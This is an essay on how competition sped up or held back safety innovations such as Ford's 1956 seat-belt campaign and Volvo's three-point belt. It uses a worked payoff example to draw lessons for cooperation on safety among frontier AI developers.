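# Safety innovation under competition in the car and aviation industries, and what it suggests for frontier AI developers

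## Why competing companies do or do not make their products safer

Cars and aircraft can kill their users and sometimes bystanders. The companies that build and operate them have competed for about a century, and in that time have adopted many safety innovations, meaning new devices, designs, tests or working practices that lower the risk of injury or death. Examples include the seat belt, the crash test and the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of high ground. Competition has sometimes sped up the adoption of these innovations and sometimes slowed it. In a race to the top, one company's safety improvement pushes its rivals to match it. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety to keep up with rivals on price, speed or features.

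These histories have become topical because frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now compete with one another too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such racing among the pressures to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Some of these developers cite cars and aircraft as examples to follow.

We can compare these histories by asking who invented each safety measure, who adopted it first, who followed, who resisted it, and what changed the behaviour of the companies that had held back.

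### Invention, first adoption and diffusion

Different companies are often responsible for different steps in technological change. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) summarises the three steps identified by the economist Joseph Schumpeter: invention is the first technical development, innovation is the first commercial introduction, and diffusion is the gradual spread to everyone else. "First adoption" is a clearer name for the middle step because "innovation" has a wider everyday meaning.

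Diffusion can take far longer than the other two. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that collision-avoidance systems first appeared on a small number of luxury cars, and that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. The institute projects that 95% of registered US vehicles will have automatic emergency braking in 2045, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

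Competition can encourage a company to develop a safety feature but slow the feature's spread to other companies. Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars, apparently in part because they had safety features that other makers did not offer. That premium gives a company a good reason to introduce a feature first, but also a reason to keep it exclusive through patents or secrecy. If rivals can copy the feature freely, they catch up quickly, but the company that paid for the research recovers less of its money. Jaffe and his co-authors point out that an innovator bears all the costs and captures only a fraction of the benefits, because patents protect imperfectly and later adopters learn from watching the early ones. For example, if a carmaker spends ten years finding out whether a device works, its competitors can learn from the result without repeating the research.

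### What pushes a company towards safety

The most direct pressure to make products safer comes from customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, imagine a $25 guard that saves a chainsaw's owner $100 in accident losses. A buyer who understands this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the manufacturer fits the guard even if no law requires it. Customers also respond to safety news, sometimes sharply. Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. A US study later blamed the drivers, which makes Audi an awkward example of market discipline, because buyers may have acted on a mistaken belief about the risk.

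A safety feature attracts buyers only if they know about it. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react weakly when harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product, and flying is a good test of this. Savage observes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records and hardly mention safety in their advertising. By contrast, economic theory predicts that some airlines will sell extra safety at a high fare and others less safety at a low one, because companies with different products compete less on price.

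His explanation is that passengers cannot tell which airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and passengers do not see pilot training or maintenance. An airline that spent more on these could not persuade passengers to pay a higher fare. Advertising its safety might even backfire by reminding people that aircraft crash. Carmakers made a similar claim, that safety does not sell, which grew up around Ford's 1956 safety campaign.

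Where customers cannot see safety, a company can also cut it unnoticed. It saves money immediately, while any resulting crashes may not happen for years. Savage cites a study by the economist Nancy Rose of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, in which a drop in operating margin from average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for small and medium-sized airlines. Crashes also reduce profits, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. Even so, there has been no industry-wide race to the bottom on safety. Savage suggests that passengers can at least recognise an airline with a notoriously bad safety record, even if they cannot rank the rest.

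Even perfectly informed buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller external harm, and the price of the product does not reflect it. The textbook case is a factory that pays for its steel and labour but not for the air it pollutes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an example from the car industry, a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose possible brake fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that markets underprovide technology for reducing pollution for two reasons: the polluter does not pay for the harm, and the inventor does not collect the full benefit. The same reasoning applies to a car bonnet shaped to reduce injuries to pedestrians.

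Liability, the second pressure, can make a company pay for some of this harm. Under US law a manufacturer may have to pay damages if it could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, if a particular unit departed from the design, or if it failed to give adequate warning. But Shavell (1984) points out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and that its victims may never sue. Insurance weakens this pressure further. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) note in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* that airlines' insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, though not the loss of customers afterwards.

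Polinsky and Shavell think liability does very little in practice to make widely sold products safer. Light-aircraft makers saw their liability costs rise from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly than before. They also cite five case studies of vehicle safety by John Graham, who found that liability had not been necessary for any improvement, although it may have hastened some. Zipursky and Goldberg replied that this evidence falls far short of proving the point. Their objection has some merit, because national accident totals could easily hide a modest effect and both industries were already regulated. Even Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for harm to strangers, where customers exert no pressure and the case for liability is stronger.

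The third pressure is the fear that one company's accident will hurt the whole industry. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, according to figures that Savage cites, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for about two and a half months, and its rivals' traffic fell 5%. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices also fall when a disaster is large. Every airline therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others.

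However, an airline's stake in its rivals' safety is small and mixed. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found signs in US share prices that a crash hurts other airlines, but also signs that some passengers switch to competitors, so a rival's crash can bring in business. In Borenstein and Zimmerman's data, even the airline that crashed lost share value that was quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society. A company that spends money to protect the industry's reputation also shares the benefit with competitors that spent nothing.

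A mandate, meaning a legal requirement to fit a device or meet a standard, does not depend on what buyers can see. It also binds every company at once, so complying puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. But regulators may know less about the risk than the companies do, have limited budgets, and may come to favor the industry they oversee. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore argues that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

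### A worked example

Suppose two carmakers each earn 20 a year before accidents and safety costs. A new device costs a company 4 to fit across its range. If a company leaves the device out, its cars have more accidents, and the bad publicity costs each company 3 in lost sales. All the numbers are invented.

If buyers cannot tell which cars have the device, neither company can charge for it. When both companies fit it, each earns 20 − 4 = 16. When neither does, each loses 3 to bad publicity from its own accidents and 3 to bad publicity from its rival's, so it earns 20 − 6 = 14. A company that fits the device alone pays for it and still loses 3 from its rival's accidents, so it earns 20 − 4 − 3 = 13, while the rival earns 20 − 3 = 17. The table shows one company's profit in each situation. In the second row, buyers can see the device, and any company that fits it earns an extra 5 from a higher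 price. In the third row, buyers cannot see the device, but a company that leaves it out is fined 10.

| | Both fit it | This company alone fits it | Only the rival fits it | Neither fits it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see it | 16 | 13 | 17 | 14 | Neither fits it |
| Buyers can see it | 21 | 18 | 17 | 14 | Both fit it |
| Mandate with a fine | 16 | 13 | 7 | 4 | Both fit it |

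In the first row, each company does better by leaving the device out, whatever its rival does. It gets 17 instead of 16 if the rival fits the device, and 14 instead of 13 if the rival does not. Both companies therefore leave it out and get 14, although each would get 16 if both fitted it. With the premium, each company does better by fitting the device. It gets 21 instead of 17 if the rival also fits it, and 18 instead of 14 if the rival does not. The fine also makes fitting the device the better choice, with 16 instead of 7 if the rival fits it and 13 instead of 4 if the rival does not.

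A small incentive is enough to make the device worth adding. It costs the company 4 and prevents 3 in its own lost sales, for a net loss of 1, so any premium or fine above 1 is enough.

The example also suggests that companies will welcome a mandate when one company's accidents hurt the other's sales. Here, a mandate raises each company's profit from 14 to 16. If each company's accidents hurt only its own sales, each would earn 17 without the device and 16 with it, and both would have reason to lobby against the law. The table leaves out injuries to pedestrians. Buyers who care about their own safety would not pay extra for a device that protected only pedestrians, and it would save the companies money only if pedestrians could sue or the accidents frightened customers away.

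### Five conditions for cooperation

The first row describes what Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem. Every company would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, and the companies can still compete on everything else. The three researchers, then at the AI developer OpenAI, set out five conditions that make cooperation more likely.

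| Condition | Meaning | In the first row above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | The probability *p* that the rival fits the device |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Raise the 16 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Raise the 13 |
| Low advantage | Defecting on a cooperative rival gains less | Lower the 17 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worth less | Lower the 14 |

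A company should cooperate when doing so has the higher expected profit, which in the example means when 16*p* + 13(1 − *p*) is greater than 17*p* + 14(1 − *p*). The left side is always smaller by 1, so trust alone cannot make cooperation more profitable, and one of the payoffs has to change. Suppose the companies share the development work, and this cuts the cost of the device from 4 to 2 when both fit it. Mutual cooperation is then worth 18, and cooperating is more profitable if a company trusts its competitor enough that *p* is above one half.

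The outside pressures change these same payoffs. When customers pay more for safety, as in the second row, a company gains more from cooperating whether or not its rival does. Fines and lawsuits reduce what it gains from defecting. Askell and her co-authors think these pressures are the most plausible reason why established industries such as pharmaceuticals do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also reward being early to market.

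Repeated dealings also help, because a company that defects can expect retaliation later. But the paper acknowledges that its model is simpler than real business. Companies cooperate to varying degrees, and may underspend on safety unintentionally. A company may also be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and so not know whether retaliation is warranted.

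## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and the claim that safety does not sell

Carmakers' best-known evidence that buyers will not pay for safety is a campaign that Ford ran for its 1956 models. Ford added new safety features and advertised them heavily, but switched its advertising to other subjects within months. Chevrolet, the rival brand owned by General Motors (GM), outsold Ford that year. The usual account, given in The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, is that the campaign did not increase sales and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, re-examined the figures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

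### From aircraft to cars

Seat belts and the research behind them came to cars from aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who began crash-injury research at Cornell University in 1940, wanted to know why some people survive falls from great heights. His 1942 paper showed that people can survive falls of 50 to 150 feet, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. DeHaven then studied air crashes and found that belts substantially reduced injuries by holding the body in place. This suggested that designers could protect people even when they could not prevent the crash.

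In 1951 an insurer, Liberty Mutual, and a belt manufacturer, Hickok, asked Cornell to study how people get hurt in cars. Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police had already begun asking officers to record injuries in detail, and Cornell built on his method. For sixty days, police and doctors in the sample areas filled in long forms about every wreck. The results, released in December 1954, showed that about 20% of crash victims were injured because they were thrown from the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many motorists believed that being "thrown clear" would save them. Cornell suggested safer door latches and seat belts, and by early 1955 the American Medical Association and the American College of Surgeons had urged carmakers to provide belts.

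Ford's safety engineer, A. L. Haynes, had spent eight years in the aviation industry and started similar research at Ford in 1951. In 1955 the company compared 81 cars with seat belts that had been in accidents with 81 that had been in accidents without them. It matched the cars by make, weight, year and seating position, and the accidents by type, point of impact, speed and how often the doors opened. Injury was about 60% lower in the cars with belts.

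The sample was small, and Ford matched the cars and crashes but not the people in them. Drivers who bought belts in the early 1950s were probably more careful than most, although matching by impact speed would remove some of that difference. Ronan reports that Cornell's later studies of accidents in 1956 Fords also found belts 60% effective, which makes the result easier to believe.

### The carmakers split

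Ford offered Cornell a large donation to expand its work. John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven as director of the car project, turned it down because money from a single carmaker might make the findings look biased. Haynes then arranged for Moore to meet executives at Chrysler and GM. Chrysler agreed at once to match Ford's grant. GM's engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, refused, and Moore's appeals to GM's president and honorary chairman failed. Between 1955 and 1957, Ford and Chrysler paid $600,000, half the project's budget.

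GM could have used the findings for free, but its objections went well beyond the cost. It thought of safety as preventing accidents, which it considered the job of driving instructors, the police and road builders. Ronan quotes a critic who said GM also believed that anything that made driving seem less fun was bad for business. GM argued that seat belts might injure the people wearing them and that customers did not want them.

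The first argument rested partly on an experiment at Ohio State University. Researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage, dropped it, and found heart damage and internal bleeding. But the restraints were window-washers' belts tied across the dogs' stomachs, so the experiment showed little about how a car belt would affect a person. Cornell had years of records from real aircraft crashes, and an engineer at its laboratory said injuries from belts were practically non-existent.

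The dispute peaked in the carmakers' trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, which set up a committee on seat belts in 1955 under GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot. Engineers from six carmakers signed a report calling belts "not essential for safe driving". They thought that it would be unethical to recommend belts before anyone knew how they affected people in major collisions, and that carmakers had no legal justification for selling them even as an option. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, although their own engineers had signed it, and the association never published it.

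If all the companies had accepted the report, none would have offered seat belts, and none would have lost customers to a rival that did. Their cooperation would have kept a safety innovation off the market, but it failed because two large companies preferred to act independently.

The association did help delay a common standard for belts. It opposed a plan by the American Standards Association to write one, on the grounds that the Society of Automotive Engineers was already working on the subject. The society published recommendations in November 1955. Early the next year the product-testing group Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt, and two-thirds failed. The failures included belts that dealers sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, and customers could not tell good belts from bad ones by looking at them.

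### The Lifeguard campaign

Ford called its 1956 safety package "Lifeguard Design". Every car had stronger door latches, a rear-view mirror backed with plastic to hold broken glass, and a steering wheel with its hub set six inches below the rim, so the wheel would give way slowly under a driver's chest. Padding for the instrument panel and sun visors was optional at $16. Seat belts were also optional, at about $9 a seat according to Curbside Classic, a car history website. Dealers charged $12 to install a pair, so two front belts came to about $30.

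The cost discouraged Ford from making seat belts standard. Each belt cost the company about $5, so putting five in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, for a device that few buyers understood. Ford limited the risk by making belts optional.

The campaign's main supporter was Robert McNamara, head of the Ford division and later US Secretary of Defense. Some colleagues, including former GM executives, thought any mention of accidents would hurt sales. McNamara showed them the Cornell findings and warned that the government would soon intervene if carmakers did nothing. He also had a commercial motive, because GM had restyled the Chevrolet for 1956 while Ford had hardly changed its cars.

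Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, for safety. Moore introduced the new models on national television. Dealers received brochures with pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets side by side, and in one live television test a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. TIME's *New Models* reports that while Ford was using safety to win customers, Benson Ford also invited the rest of the industry to join a safety sales campaign.

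GM had said that it would not offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it had decided to sell them as an option. This is a small example of a race to the top, because the change came within months of Ford's announcement and no law required it. Chevrolet still advertised mainly speed, with the slogan "the hot one's even hotter", and Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* notes that it did not promote its belts heavily. GM had also been fitting safety latches to all its cars since June 1955, but TIME found that it announced this only when asked about its safety plans. GM seems to have objected more to advertising safety than to fitting some of the equipment.

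Ford kept pace with GM until late December, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January 1956 Ford's top management told its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. New advertisements followed in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising did not mention safety.

### Did safety sell?

The claim that safety does not sell combines two claims: that customers will not pay for a safety device when a dealer offers it, and that advertising safety does not help a company sell more cars.

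Ford's safety options sold well. In a press release of November 1956, it announced that one in seven buyers had ordered belts and 45% had ordered padding. Other new options had mostly started more slowly, with 6% of customers choosing tinted glass, 4% power steering and 25% an automatic gearbox in their first years. Ronan also gives a lower count for belts, 11.2% of 1956 Fords, without explaining the difference. Dealers certainly ran short of belts. McNamara told Congress that the makers of belt buckles, who mostly supplied aircraft, had been selling about 50 a month when Ford wanted 1,000 a day.

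Belts sold well for a new option, but even on the higher count, six out of seven buyers did not buy them and were left unprotected. Across the industry, probably no more than 5 to 7% of people who bought a 1956 car also bought belts.

The second question is harder. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, which looks terrible until one sees that the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. (Ronan also counts the cars that the industry produced, and that total fell by only about 15%, so the measures do not mix.) Market shares are a better guide. These are the percentages of the US new-car market that Ronan gives:

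| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford company, all brands | 30.8 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 30.4 |
| Ford brand | 25.3 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Chevrolet | 25.6 | 22.8 | 26.3 | 24.3 |

Ford's market share rose in 1956, the year its safety campaign was supposed to have driven customers away. It was the company's highest share since 1928, except for 1954, when Ford picked up many of Chrysler's customers. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence of a sales calamity.

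But the Ford brand gained 1.2 points while Chevrolet gained 3.5, widening Chevrolet's lead from 0.9 points to 3.2. GM's total share stayed at 50.8%, so its other brands lost as much as Chevrolet gained. Ford executives who watched only their closest competitor had some reason to feel they were losing. In 1957, with its advertising back on styling and performance, Ford overtook Chevrolet.

Those results have several possible explanations. Chevrolet had new styling in 1956 and had begun winning stock-car races, so it might have gained just as much if Ford had never mentioned safety. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they expected in a bad year. They may have been right, but many of them had a stake in the campaign, and nobody can know how many cars Ford would have sold without it. The annual figures are also an imprecise measure of the campaign's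 effect, because Ford ran its safety advertisements for only part of the year.

In a survey at the Chicago Automobile Show, 31% of people who wanted to buy a Ford gave safety as their major reason. Of those who bought a 1956 Ford, 14% told the company that safety had been their most important motive. Both figures may be too high, because safety is a respectable answer to give a researcher, but they still suggest that the campaign attracted some customers. Nothing in the sales record indicates that it drove many away.

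Ford's campaign alone is enough to disprove the claim that nobody will pay for safety. It cannot show how much safety advertising adds to sales, because Ford's main rival changed its product at the same time as Ford changed its message. The campaign was also too short to show whether demand would have grown as people got used to seat belts.

The industry's other example was Nash, a smaller carmaker that put belts in about 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later it found that only about 1,000 had been used. George Romney, who later ran the company Nash became part of, told Congress that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out. But the belts came with Nash's reclining seats, and Curbside Classic points out that Nash's brochures did not promote them. Unlike Ford's customers, who paid extra for belts, most of these customers had never asked for them.

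A seat belt protects only someone who fastens it, and Ford's sales figures show how many customers bought belts but not how many used them, which Nash did count. Romney himself became more hopeful, remarking when the 1957 models came out that some innovations do better on a second try, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Maintaining the Focus* (2024).

### Did GM press Ford to stop?

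Ford's executives blamed falling sales for the retreat, but the consumer advocate Ralph Nader blamed GM. In the 1972 edition of his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, as Ronan recounts, Nader alleged that a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object strongly. GM executives then supposedly appealed to several senior people at Ford who had once worked for GM, including the chairman, Ernest Breech, arguing that Ford was hurting sales for the whole industry by making customers think about collisions and casualties.

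The story is plausible because GM did hold that view, the former GM men were at Ford, and the alleged call came shortly before the January order. But Nader had given a different account in the earlier edition, excerpted in Indie Auto's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2013). There he wrote that the campaign ended after an internal struggle at Ford, won by people who agreed with GM's analysis. Ford's managers could have reached that decision without the call, after watching Chevrolet pull ahead. Ronan treats GM's pressure as a fact in places, which is more than his evidence supports.

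If Nader was right, GM was protecting the industry's shared reputation. It wanted Ford to talk less about danger rather than make safer cars, because it thought such talk would hurt sales more than the danger itself. An airline that fears a competitor's crash, by contrast, wants that competitor to be safer.

### What remained after the advertising stopped

Ronan writes that Ford kept the Lifeguard package for 1957 but introduced no new safety features. The Federal Highway Administration's history contradicts the second claim, listing stronger door locks, recessed knobs and more resilient padding on the 1957 Fords. GM's 1957 cars had steering wheels with recessed hubs, Chrysler's had energy-absorbing steering wheels and padded instrument panels, and American Motors made padded panels standard. Chevrolet also produced a film for its dealers called *Safety Built In*, probably in response to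 Ford, according to *1957 Chevrolet* from Mac's Motor City Garage.

Some of this diffusion may already have been under way, since carmakers design models well in advance and all of them could read Cornell's findings. Still, the industry did not return to its 1955 designs after Ford backed away from advertising safety.

Belts fared worse, because they depended on customers asking for them and then wearing them. Ronan thinks that Ford was the only organisation with the money and the will to teach the public about belts, and that its retreat delayed progress by almost a decade. Belts also remained known as unpopular. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), people at the Ad Council, which runs public-service advertising, worried that a seat belt campaign would be as unpopular as the belts.

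Ronan estimates that the delay led to 200,000 deaths. He takes Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year and multiplies it by ten. That is far more than the campaign could have saved. New cars replace old ones slowly, most buyers in 1956 declined belts, and some of those who bought them probably left them unfastened. A longer campaign would have saved some fraction of that number, but the available figures are not enough to determine what fraction.

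Volvo introduced a better design, the three-point belt, three years after Ford's campaign. Federal regulation of car safety followed in 1966, as McNamara had warned his colleagues it would if the industry did not act.

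## Volvo's three-point seat belt and its opened patent

The belt in nearly every modern car crosses the chest and the hips and fastens beside the seat. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, designed it in 1958, and Volvo began fitting it a year later. The belt spread slowly, contrary to the popular account in which Volvo gave the patent away and the belt soon spread around the world. There is little evidence from the time about the patent.

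### The faults of earlier belts

The lap belts Ford sold in 1956 held a person's hips but let the head and chest swing forward. Many belts also had a buckle over the stomach that could injure organs in a fast crash, according to Lemelson-MIT's profile *Nils Bohlin*.

Sweden's most common belt was a single diagonal strap across the chest. It came from the state power company, Vattenfall, whose employees were having more and more road accidents. According to Vattenfall, carmakers showed little interest when it asked them for belts, because they thought belts would make motorists see driving as dangerous. GM worried that Ford's advertising would have the same effect. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, therefore designed a belt themselves and tested their ideas by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. A surgeon who advised Vattenfall also knew Volvo's new president,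 Gunnar Engellau, and interested him in belts. Volvo offered the diagonal belt as an accessory in 1957 and made it standard on its sports models in 1958.

Volvo also began investigating accidents involving its cars and soon found faults in the belt. *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) lists two: the belt did not reliably keep people inside the car when a door opened, and wearers could slide down underneath it, which engineers call submarining. Volvo had hired Bohlin from the aircraft maker Saab, where he worked on ejection seats, and asked him to design something better.

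### Bohlin's geometry

Belts with both a chest strap and a hip strap already existed. Bohlin objected in his US patent, *Safety belt*, that they passed much of the load to the backrest and pressed down on the spine. Even at low speed, a crash could bend the backrest forward or tear the seat from its fastenings, and the belt would no longer hold the person safely.

Bohlin attached his belt to the car instead of the seat. It has three mountings, one behind and to the side of the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. A single strap runs from the shoulder mounting across the chest to the floor mounting on the opposite side. There it passes through a loop and returns across the hips to the third mounting. The chest and hip sections form a V with its point beside the hip.

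The low, fixed point of the V keeps the hip strap on the pelvis, one of the strongest parts of the body, and stops the chest strap from pulling it up into the soft abdomen. Because the strap slides through the loop, one adjustment tightens both parts, and the wearer can fasten the belt with one hand. Bohlin thought this convenience was as important as the protection. In 2002 he said that the pilots he had worked with would put on almost anything, but people in cars "don't want to be uncomfortable even for a minute" (*Nils Bohlin, 82; Swede Invented Lifesaving 3-Point Car Safety Belt*, Los Angeles Times).

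Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, a crash researcher from Cornell, designed an earlier three-point belt that combined shoulder and lap straps, according to *Who Invented Seat Belts*. Its US patent dates from 1955. The straps met at a buckle on the abdomen, forming a Y. In the Y-shaped belts later sold for cars, a short strap joined the buckle to the floor, so wearers could move the buckle higher for comfort, and in a crash the buckle could injure the organs the belt was supposed to protect. Volvo has described the Griswold belt as an aircraft design, but the patent's text, quoted in Suiter Swantz IP's *Patent of the Day*, covers vehicle seats in general and also mentions dentists' chairs.

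Because of this older belt, the Swedish patent office was unsure whether Bohlin had invented anything new, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. He did get his patents, but the American one, granted in 1962, covers a particular arrangement of straps and mountings. Other companies could probably combine a chest strap with a hip strap without copying that arrangement. The Swedish belt maker Klippan, for example, applied for a patent on its own Y-shaped belt in 1957. Opening Bohlin's patent gave rivals access to the best layout, but they already had other ways to make a seat belt.

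### What is known about the release of the patent

Volvo Cars wrote in January 2009 that it had "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers, and repeated this in August in *A Million Lives Saved Since Volvo Invented the Three-Point Safety Belt*. Lemelson-MIT places that decision around 1963, when every new Volvo had the belt. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* specifies that others could use the design "without payment or claims", since "available" alone would not rule out a fee.

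The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction called Volvo's sharing of the patent well documented, but it lists only the January 2009 press release and articles published between 2010 and 2019 as sources. It also found that a widely shared quotation attributed to Volvo, that the belt had "more value as a free life saving tool", was a British motoring website's own wording from 2013.

No licence, published terms or announcement from the 1960s appears to be publicly available, and none of these accounts cites one. Bohlin's two histories of the belt, *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977) and the 1981 paper, describe Volvo's other contributions at length but do not mention a free patent.

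That silence is weak evidence against the story, because Bohlin was writing for safety researchers, who had little reason to care about licensing. Some indirect evidence also supports the story. Sweden required three-point belts in the front seats of new cars from the 1969 model year, about ten years after Bohlin applied for his patent. Other carmakers selling there must have been able to use his layout or something close to it, and none of the accounts mentions a royalty or a lawsuit. Volvo probably did let its rivals use the design, but it is unclear when it decided to and on what terms.

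### The 1967 accident study

Volvo's best evidence for the belt came from its customers' accidents. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) covered more than 28,000 crashes, mostly involving two car models, with 37,511 people in the front seats. Almost all the cars had belts, but on average people wore only 26% of them. Unbelted people died in accidents at all speeds, while nobody wearing a belt died in an accident below 60 mph. The reduction in injuries ranged from 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury.

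Most of the 37,511 people in the study were unbelted, and three people wearing belts died. The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968), a New Zealand newspaper report on the study, gives a total of 51 deaths and adds that the belts of the three who died seemed to have been too loose. Popular accounts often get this wrong. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*, for example, says that all 37,511 people wore belts and none died.

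These counts suggest that the death rate was about 80% lower with a belt. If 26% of the people in the front seats wore belts, there were about 9,800 belt wearers, of whom 3 died, or 0.3 per thousand. The newspaper's total of 42,813 people in the cars leaves about 33,000 without belts, of whom 48 died, or 1.5 per thousand. The estimate is rough because only three belt wearers died, and one or two more deaths would have changed it considerably.

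The comparison has other weaknesses. Older people wore belts more often, and people who buckle up may also drive more carefully. Volvo was also studying its own product. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) reports that cases entered the data when owners brought damaged cars to a dealer under Volvo's guarantee. But the cars and belts were nearly identical, which removes a major source of error. Volvo's data from 1974 to 1976 still showed 68% fewer severe and fatal injuries among belt wearers, but only 24% fewer injuries of all kinds.

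*Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (Nelson, 1971) examined 160 collisions from GM's files in which someone had worn both a lap and a shoulder belt, and found that 99% of the wearers had minor injuries or none. The study had no unbelted comparison group, but its result does little to support GM's warning in the 1950s that belts might injure people.

It is harder to show that Bohlin's belt was much better than simpler ones. The Press mentions a British report that found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts, and a Dutch institute concluded in 1976 that three-point and lap belts were about equally effective. Bohlin replied that the Dutch study had probably counted many poor Y-shaped belts as three-point belts, and that it included too few severe injuries to reveal a difference. Both objections are reasonable, but the size of his belt's advantage remains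 uncertain.

### Why other carmakers adopted it

Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of its cars in the Nordic market in 1959, and in the United States and its other markets in 1963. Customers were sceptical at first, so Volvo hired a racing driver, Orvar Aspholm, who rolled cars over at up to 49 mph in front of crowds and climbed out unhurt.

Seat belts caught on quickly in Sweden, where more than three-quarters of new cars had them by 1961, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. But most were diagonal belts, and until the mid-1960s three-point belts were almost exclusive to Volvo. Klippan, which supplied belts to Saab's car business, sold diagonal belts and then Y-shaped ones before switching to Volvo's layout in 1964.

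Bohlin thought belt makers preferred the Y shape because it was easier to install and market. He did not mention the patent as an obstacle. If Volvo did release the patent immediately, its competitors left a free and apparently better design almost unused for about five years.

Regulation then removed the alternatives. In July 1966, new Swedish rules excluded diagonal belts from seats next to a door and, in practice, Y-shaped belts from every seat. Bohlin gives these dates for when Volvo introduced each type of belt as standard, at first only in some markets, and when Sweden required it:

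| Equipment | Standard on Volvos | Required in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts, front | 1959 | 1969 model year |
| Belts, rear | 1967 | 1970 model year |
| Self-retracting belts, front | 1968 | 1974 model year |
| Self-retracting belts, rear | 1971 | 1975 model year |

Volvo was four to ten years ahead of the law on most of these. Abroad, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968 and Germany from 1974. Bohlin wrote in 1977 that many other carmakers had adopted some of his belt's features, "partly due to regulations". The dates suggest that regulation played a larger part in this than the free patent. Volvo says the design was open to everyone before the mandates, but few companies used it.

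The open patent may still have made the mandates easier to pass. A government would hesitate to require a device if one company could charge all its competitors for it. Volvo also gave regulators evidence. Bohlin believed that his 1967 study was decisive when US officials considered whether to keep their shoulder belt requirement, and again when Australian governments considered whether to make people wear belts.

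### Getting people to wear belts

Even in Volvos, only 25 to 30% of people in the front seats wore their belts in 1965 and 1966. Volvo made its belts more convenient with a reel that took up the slack and locked in an emergency, and later added a "fasten seat belt" reminder. The reel increased belt use by about 25% and the reminder by 64%. By the end of 1974, 70% of people in the front seats of recent Volvos wore their belts voluntarily.

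The Australian state of Victoria went further at the end of 1970, when it introduced the first law requiring people to wear belts. Volvo Cars, which dates the law to 1971, reports that traffic deaths fell by 18% in the law's first year. Sweden followed in January 1975, and belt use in Volvos rose to about 95%. Germany made wearing a belt compulsory in 1976, but use remained at around 60% until the government introduced fines in 1984, and then rose above 90%.

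Estimates of how much the Swedish law helped vary widely. An official analysis found about 12% fewer deaths among people in cars. Volvo's own accident data showed severe and fatal injuries falling by 45% for drivers and 67% for front-seat passengers. The official figure covers all cars and only deaths, so the two results need not match. A simple calculation can still test Volvo's numbers.

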